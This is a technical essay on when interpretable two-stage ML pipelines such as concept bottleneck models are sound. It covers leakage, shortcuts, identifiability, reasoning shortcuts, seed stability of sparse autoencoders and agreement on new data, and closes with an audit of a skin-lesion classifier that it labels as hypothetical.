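When a head receives only yes-or-no concepts, they fully determine its prediction, even if the prediction is wrong. So Espinosa Zarlenga isn't quite right to reply that no concept model can fully explain its predictions if the concepts are incomplete. A model with "black wings" as its only yes-or-no concept would rate crow and raven equally likely, and a birdwatcher could tell that it had no basis for choosing. The hybrid would usually name the right bird, but without giving a reason the birdwatcher could check. The hybrid's explanation is still useful, but only if the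 user knows that it is partial.

His definition also allows the named part to leak if R contains the same information. Suppose the "black wings" score is 0.95 for crows and 0.75 for ravens, and an unnamed unit also identifies the species. Once we know the unnamed unit's value, the score adds no information about the answer, so the localisation condition holds. But the head could still use the gap between the two scores, and the explanation would be as misleading as before.

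### Shortcuts and changed conditions

A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that works on the training data for the wrong reason, such as the background behind a bird. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this a legitimate concern but sets it aside, because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, by contrast, classifies leakage itself as a form of shortcut learning.

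He is right that removing leakage wouldn't remove every shortcut. For example, a network can infer the colour of a hidden tail from the bird's head and still give scores that match the labels exactly. But his sufficiency condition makes one kind of shortcut more likely. Suppose most of the ravens in the training photographs stand on snow and most of the crows stand on grass. The background then provides information about the species that the concepts don't, and this information counts towards I(Y; X | C). The condition requires R to include it, and L_int rewards the network for putting it there.

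If the model later receives a photograph of a crow on snow, it may answer "raven". A birdwatcher who checks the score for black wings will find it correct, and setting it to 1 won't change the answer, because the intervention doesn't change R. Keeping R separate from the scores prevents corrections from altering useful information, but it also prevents them from removing the shortcut.

Espinosa Zarlenga cites his own earlier work as evidence that leakage can also severely weaken interventions when new data differ from the training data. His experiments in defence of leakage use the standard datasets and don't test such a change.

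An engineer could test the hybrid on birds with shuffled backgrounds, as Koh and colleagues did with their models. The engineer would run the test once with the hybrid's 500 unnamed units working normally and once with those units held at their average values. If the units mostly capture real features of the birds, they should still improve accuracy. If they mostly capture the backgrounds, the model should do better without them.

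## Under what conditions is such a pipeline considered sound?

A two-stage pipeline is sound if it supports the claim that engineers make for it. If they claim only that its predictions are accurate, they can test it like any other model. If they also claim that the readable part shows how the system reaches its predictions, they have to show more than accuracy. Research on these pipelines suggests seven conditions for the larger claim:

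- Identifiability: the training information leaves only one possible meaning for each feature or concept.
- Agreement: if the readable model explains a separate network, the two give the same answers on new kinds of data as well as on familiar data.
- Stability: training again from a different random start gives much the same features and the same readable model.
- Necessity: a readable model fitted directly on the raw inputs does clearly worse.
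- Validity: each score follows its named concept on the task's own data, since otherwise the explanation names the wrong thing; engineers can check this with an oracle head or a labelled sample, and it often fails when the concept labels come from other images or other models.
- Completeness: the concepts contain everything in the input that helps to predict the answer, or the engineers declare what else reaches the head, because undeclared information makes the explanation partial; a rise in accuracy after adding unnamed features reveals a gap, and most concept lists have one.
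- Response to corrections: replacing wrong scores with true labels improves the predictions, as it should if the head uses the concepts as named; models trained on good concept labels usually pass this test, and models with a lot of leakage often fail it.

### Why data alone don't determine the features

Suppose a collection of pictures shows one shape that varies only in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂. The two vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We can mix them as follows:

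u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. They contain the same information as z₁ and z₂, because z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2. A network could describe every picture equally well with u₁ and u₂, even though making the shape larger changes both. Nothing in the pictures favours size and brightness over the mixtures, and collecting more wouldn't help.

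*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem is general. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every mixture depends on every factor, yet the mixtures have exactly the same distribution as the factors. A method that receives only the data therefore can't tell the factors from their mixtures. Bell curves are the easy case because rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, but the theorem also covers other distributions, such as factors spread evenly over a range.

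The task may still be possible in practice, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. Real data have structure, and a training method might happen to favour the factors that people would name. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of simple pictures. The networks compressed each picture into ten numbers and rebuilt it from them. The study covered six methods for separating the factors, six strengths for each method's penalty, and 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

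The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Engineers without labels for the factors also had no reliable way to recognise a good network. The settings that worked best on one dataset produced a network at least as good as a randomly chosen one in only 59.3% of trials on another dataset. These networks and pictures were simple by today's standards, so the percentages may not apply to a modern backbone, although the theorem doesn't depend on the size of the network.

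Extra information can rule out the mixtures. Labels for the factors do so most directly. Locatello and colleagues also suggest using the order of frames in a video, letting the system interact with what it observes, or grouping images that have something in common. Suppose, for example, that engineers know certain pairs of pictures show shapes of the same size but different brightness. Within each pair, u₁ and u₂ both change. If training requires one number to stay constant within every pair, that number can depend only on size.

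Most backbones in two-stage pipelines are trained on labels for the final answer, such as a bird's species. These labels rule out fewer mixtures than one might expect. If the answer depends on size alone, a linear head can use u₁ + u₂, which is size multiplied by √2, so training doesn't push the network to represent size as a separate number.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

The same ambiguity can affect named concepts. In a neuro-symbolic system, a network predicts concepts and a logical rule turns them into an answer. People often write the rule themselves and hope that training on answers alone will teach the network the right concepts. Researchers call it a reasoning shortcut when the network gets the answers right using the wrong concepts.

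*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two training examples. A picture of a 4 and a 5 has the answer 9, and a picture of a 3 and a 2 has the answer 5. The network reads each digit separately, and the rule adds the two readings. The table shows the intended readings and two of the alternatives.

| Digit in the picture | Intended reading | Swapped reading | Another reading |
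|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum for 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum for 3 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum for 2 and 4 (new) | 6 | 8 | 7 |

All three sets of readings fit the training examples perfectly, but only the intended one gives the right answer for the new pair. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 sets of readings fit in total, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

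Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give this count in general form. Let g be the true concepts of an example, β the rule, and α a map from the true concepts to the ones that the network reports. The number of maps that fit is

Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

where 1{…} again counts 1 for each map that meets the condition. One of these maps is correct and the rest are shortcuts. The formula contains the four things that engineers can change: the rule, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective, and the maps that the network's design allows.

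In the example, two more sums are enough. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the training data forces the network to read 2 as 2, and therefore 3 as 3. Adding 2 + 4 = 6 then forces it to read 4 as 4 and 5 as 5. Training on the products of the original pairs instead would help much less. The conditions a + b = 9 and a × b = 20 allow both 4, 5 and 5, 4, and 2 and 3 can be swapped in the same way, so four sets of readings would remain. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind, in which exchanging two concepts leaves every constraint satisfied.

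More data can't resolve an ambiguity caused by a symmetry in the rule itself. Suppose three concepts are each 0 or 1, and the answer is whether their total is odd. A network that reports the opposite value for two of them always gets the answer right, even if training covers all eight combinations.

Marconato and colleagues measured how often networks take such shortcuts. For each of three neuro-symbolic methods, they trained networks until 30 had fitted the data almost perfectly. On the task with three concepts, all the networks had taken a shortcut. On the task of adding two digits, between 83% and 100% had, even though the training data included every pair. These networks processed both digits together, so they could report a 5 and a 4 when the picture showed a 4 and a 5. When they made each concept depend only on its own part of the input, none of the networks took a shortcut. This works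 for addition because the data include pairs of equal digits, such as 3 + 3 = 6, and each such pair allows only one reading of its digit.

Separate processing fails if too many combinations are missing from the training data. With only 16 of the 100 pairs present, F1 scores, which here run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and false detections, were between 85 and 99 for the answers but at most 0.3 for the concepts. Adding labels for some concepts and a penalty that encourages the network to use all ten digits raised the concept scores to 88 and 99 for two of the methods but only to 42 for the third.

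Another test used real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. Using concept labels raised the system's score on the concepts from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its score on the correct actions from 71.4 to 68.2. The concept score stayed low partly because some of the labels were poor.

A driving system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop for both. But Marconato and colleagues point out that if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive on when people are in the road.

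### When the head is learned too

Most two-stage pipelines fit the head to data rather than starting with a correct rule, which gives the system more ways to go wrong. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They accept reordered or renamed concepts as long as the head corrects for the change, because people can recover the right names later. Any other solution that fits the training data counts as a shortcut. In a small version of a task that asks whether the sum of two digits is odd, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the system has to learn it.

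The experiments compare a system given the correct rule with a concept bottleneck model (CBM) that had to learn its head. Neither received any concept labels. Each cell gives the F1 score for the answers, then for the concepts.

| Task | Rule given | Head learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 99 / 43 | 90 / 9 |
| Classifying scenes of simple objects | 99 / 25 | 99 / 19 |

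Adding two digits has no shortcuts when the network reads them separately, and both systems learned the right concepts on this task. The other tasks can be solved without learning the right concepts. For example, whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd, so a network can answer correctly without distinguishing a 3 from a 7.

In another test, the training data left out every pair in which an even digit came before an odd one. The CBM scored 99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 1 on the missing kind. With labels for every digit, it still scored only 40 on the missing kind, so learning the right concepts isn't enough if the head has never seen some of their combinations. Its score on the missing kind rose to 97 when the researchers also trained the head on examples that linked the true digits to the right answers.

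Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, every model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts and the right rule, apart from order and names. The proof assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the head is never more confident when it receives a blend of two concept combinations with different answers than when it receives one of them. Medical tasks often break these assumptions, because two patients with the same signs can have different diseases.

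Engineers can test identifiability in two ways. If they know the rule, they can count the maps that fit their training data. If they don't, they can leave some combinations of concepts out of training, then measure the concept scores on them. Marconato and colleagues write in their 2025 overview that shortcuts are common in benchmarks but that their frequency in real applications is hard to gauge. Pipelines with good human labels for each concept are the least exposed to shortcuts. Those that assign meanings to unlabelled features, including the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), depend much more on luck.

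### Agreement on new data

When a readable model explains a network that still makes the decisions, engineers usually measure how often the two agree on held-out data of the same kind. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such agreement carries over to other data. They trained small transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. The network had to predict the type of each closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. They counted only closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

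The networks were perfect on patterns of opening and closing they had seen with other bracket types, and almost perfect on new patterns. On strings with deeper nesting, they were right about 75% of the time.

A transformer draws information from earlier positions by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier one. In the transformer Friedman and colleagues studied, each list had 32 numbers. They found the directions in which the lists varied most across 1,000 training strings and simplified the network by keeping only a few of those directions. With four directions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions diverged considerably from the original's, although the original still got almost everything right.

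The strongest directions encoded little more than whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was usually enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings. The network encoded the exact depth in weaker directions, which the simplification removed, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the network.

In another simplification, the researchers restricted each position's attention to its single best match among earlier positions. The simplified network agreed with the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Cranmer and colleagues' dark-matter formula was also more accurate than its network on unfamiliar data. Higher accuracy is useful if the simpler model is used to make decisions, but it makes that model a worse guide to the network's mistakes.

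Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java programs and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on the other languages. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the program, where simplifying one attention unit left 75% agreement on Java and as little as 61% on another language. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, or in one test on a dataset of short written instructions, so agreement sometimes carries over.

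These experiments used small networks and simplified one component at a time, and none of the simplified versions was a tree or a sparse linear model. The risk is the same for any readable model that engineers fit on familiar data. An average can also hide the problem. If 2% of cases are rare, and a tree agrees with a network on 70% of those and 99% of the rest, overall agreement is still 98.4%. Engineers should therefore report agreement separately for each new camera, hospital or group of patients.

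### Does a new seed give the same explanation?

If two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different explanations, at least one of those explanations doesn't describe a fixed fact about the data. Most measurements of this variation between seeds concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They matched each unit in one SAE with a unit in the other and counted the two units as shared if the cosines between their incoming weights and between their outgoing weights were both at least 0.7. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of 32,768 units were shared. On the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 units were shared.

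Many of the unshared units had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, yet its closest match in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. So a convincing description is no evidence that a unit would appear again. SAEs that penalise the total activity of their units were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the most active ones. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of smaller SAEs with such a penalty had found over 90% of units shared.

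In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 units each on GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a unit from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most units reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Paulo and Belrose used different models and SAE sizes, so the higher figure here isn't evidence of progress.

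The unstable units were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Switching them off did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the language model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. But as a group, the unstable units covered nearly the same directions in every run. This looks like the ambiguity between z and u, in which each run finds the same region of the representation but divides it differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that SAEs can behave alike without having the same features.

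Suppose a head uses five SAE units chosen at random, each with a 75% chance of reappearing in a new run. All five would reappear only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of the time. The chance would probably be higher for a real head, because it would rely more on the units that carry more information, and these are mostly stable. Engineers can raise it further by training several SAEs and keeping the units that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs this way that were more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well. Without this step, a pipeline such as Mechanistic CBM, which takes its list of concepts from a single SAE, could end up with a different list after each run.

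Engineers can also test the stability of the readable model. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example, gathers CBMs whose accuracy is within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model's, then compares their concept predictions and the importance they give to each concept. It also counts how many different concepts appear in at least one model's top ten. If 20 models all have the same top ten, the count is 10. With a count of 60, a reader should not treat one model's top ten as the only good explanation.

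### Is the network needed at all?

If a readable model fitted on the raw inputs does as well as the pipeline, the other conditions don't matter, because engineers can use the simpler model and avoid the network's unexplained features. Rudin argues that this is often the case for tables with meaningful columns. The comparison has to be fair, because a network can look necessary when the simpler model was fitted carelessly. On the credit data, for example, better-prepared columns alone improved logistic regression. For photographs, nobody expects a small model to work on single pixels, so the pipeline should be compared with a small model fitted on measurements that people can define, such as the width of a mole.

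The pipeline and the simpler model should be tested on the same cases. Suppose that, out of n cases, only the pipeline is right in b and only the simpler model is right in c. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. With n = 1,000, b = 60 and c = 40, the pipeline is 2 percentage points more accurate with a standard error of 1 point, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Even a real gain of 2 points may not justify a system that is harder to check.

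In published results, networks helped greatly with the bird photographs but not in the credit challenge. Many papers on concept models compare them only with their own backbone, which doesn't show whether the network helped.

### What changes when the network is discarded

Several conditions are needed only because a network supplies the interpretable model's inputs, so they don't apply when that model makes the decisions by itself from the raw inputs.

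| Condition | If the network stays | If engineers discard it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Applies | Lapses, because people already know what the inputs are |
| Agreement | Applies if the readable model explains a separate network | Lapses; accuracy on new data matters instead |
| Stability | Applies | Applies only to conclusions that people draw from the model |
| Necessity | Applies | Matters less, because an unneeded network only wastes training time |
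| Validity | Applies | Lapses, unless another model measures the inputs |
| Completeness | Applies | Lapses for explanations; a missing input can still lower accuracy |
| Response to corrections | Applies | Correcting an input changes the prediction exactly as the formula or tree shows |

The least obvious requirement is stability, meaning that different random seeds give the same result. A formula for the density of dark matter can predict well even if other seeds don't reproduce it. But a physicist who interprets a cut-off distance in the formula as a fact about nature needs to know whether other seeds give the same distance.

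The table assumes that the raw inputs are trustworthy. If a language model fills in a "smoker" column by reading doctors' notes, the system still contains a network, and engineers have to check that column as they would a concept score.

### Auditing a skin-lesion pipeline

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a hospital wants to use a post-hoc CBM to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The backbone is frozen. The engineers learned eight concepts, including "blue-whitish veil" and "irregular streaks", from images that dermatologists at another hospital had labelled. A sparse linear head turns the eight scores into a prediction. On 2,000 of the hospital's own photographs, half of them showing malignant lesions, the pipeline is 82% accurate.

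Identifiability comes first because it affects what the scores can mean. The dermatologists' labels rule out most wrong interpretations of them. But 46 of the 50 example images with a veil also show irregular streaks, and almost none of the images without a veil do, so either sign would explain the veil labels almost equally well. The engineers need images that show one sign without the other. Until they have such images, they should combine the two signs into one concept called "veil or streaks".

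Whether the CBM needs to pass the agreement test depends on what the hospital claims. The CBM makes its own predictions, so they don't have to match those of the backbone's original classifier. However, a partner clinic still uses that classifier and wants to show its patients the CBM's explanations. The two models agree on 96% of photographs from the camera used in training but on only 81% from the clinic's newer camera, so the clinic shouldn't present the CBM's explanations as the reasons for its own classifier's predictions.

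To check stability, the engineers refit the concepts and the head ten times, each time with a different random selection of example images. The same three concepts have the largest weights in nine of the ten runs. This suggests that the fitted parts are stable, but it doesn't show what would happen with a different backbone.

To test whether the network is necessary, they fit a small additive model that uses the patient's age and the lesion's width, asymmetry and number of colours, all of which nurses can record. The pipeline is right and the additive model wrong in 130 of the 2,000 cases, and the reverse is true in 70. The network therefore improves accuracy by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7, and the hospital has to decide whether that is worth the extra checks.

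A dermatologist then labels the concepts in 200 of the hospital's photographs to test validity. Only 20 of the lesions have a veil. The veil score detects 8 of these and reports 2 veils that aren't there, so it is right for 8 + 178 = 186 photographs, or 93%. Predicting "no veil" every time would be right for 180. The veil concept fails the test, probably because the other hospital's images look different, and the engineers should learn it again from local photographs.

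The eight concepts also leave out useful information in the photographs. When the engineers add a second linear model that reads all the backbone's features, accuracy rises from 82% to 85%. If accuracy had stayed the same, the list could still have been incomplete, since the backbone may have discarded something useful. The hospital can leave the extra model out and accept the lower accuracy, or keep it and show doctors how much of each prediction comes from unnamed features.

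Finally, the engineers replace the concept scores for the 200 labelled photographs with the dermatologist's answers. Correcting the seven concepts other than the veil fixes 14 wrong predictions and makes 4 right ones wrong. Correcting only the veil fixes 1 and makes 5 wrong. Six changes are too few to prove much, but the head may have learned to use the faulty veil score for something other than veils. After replacing the veil concept, the engineers would have to refit the head and repeat the tests of stability, validity and corrections.

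The hospital could avoid much of this work by having a dermatologist record the eight signs for each patient and using a small points table instead of the network. It would no longer need to determine what a score responds to, but it would have to check whether two dermatologists record the same signs.
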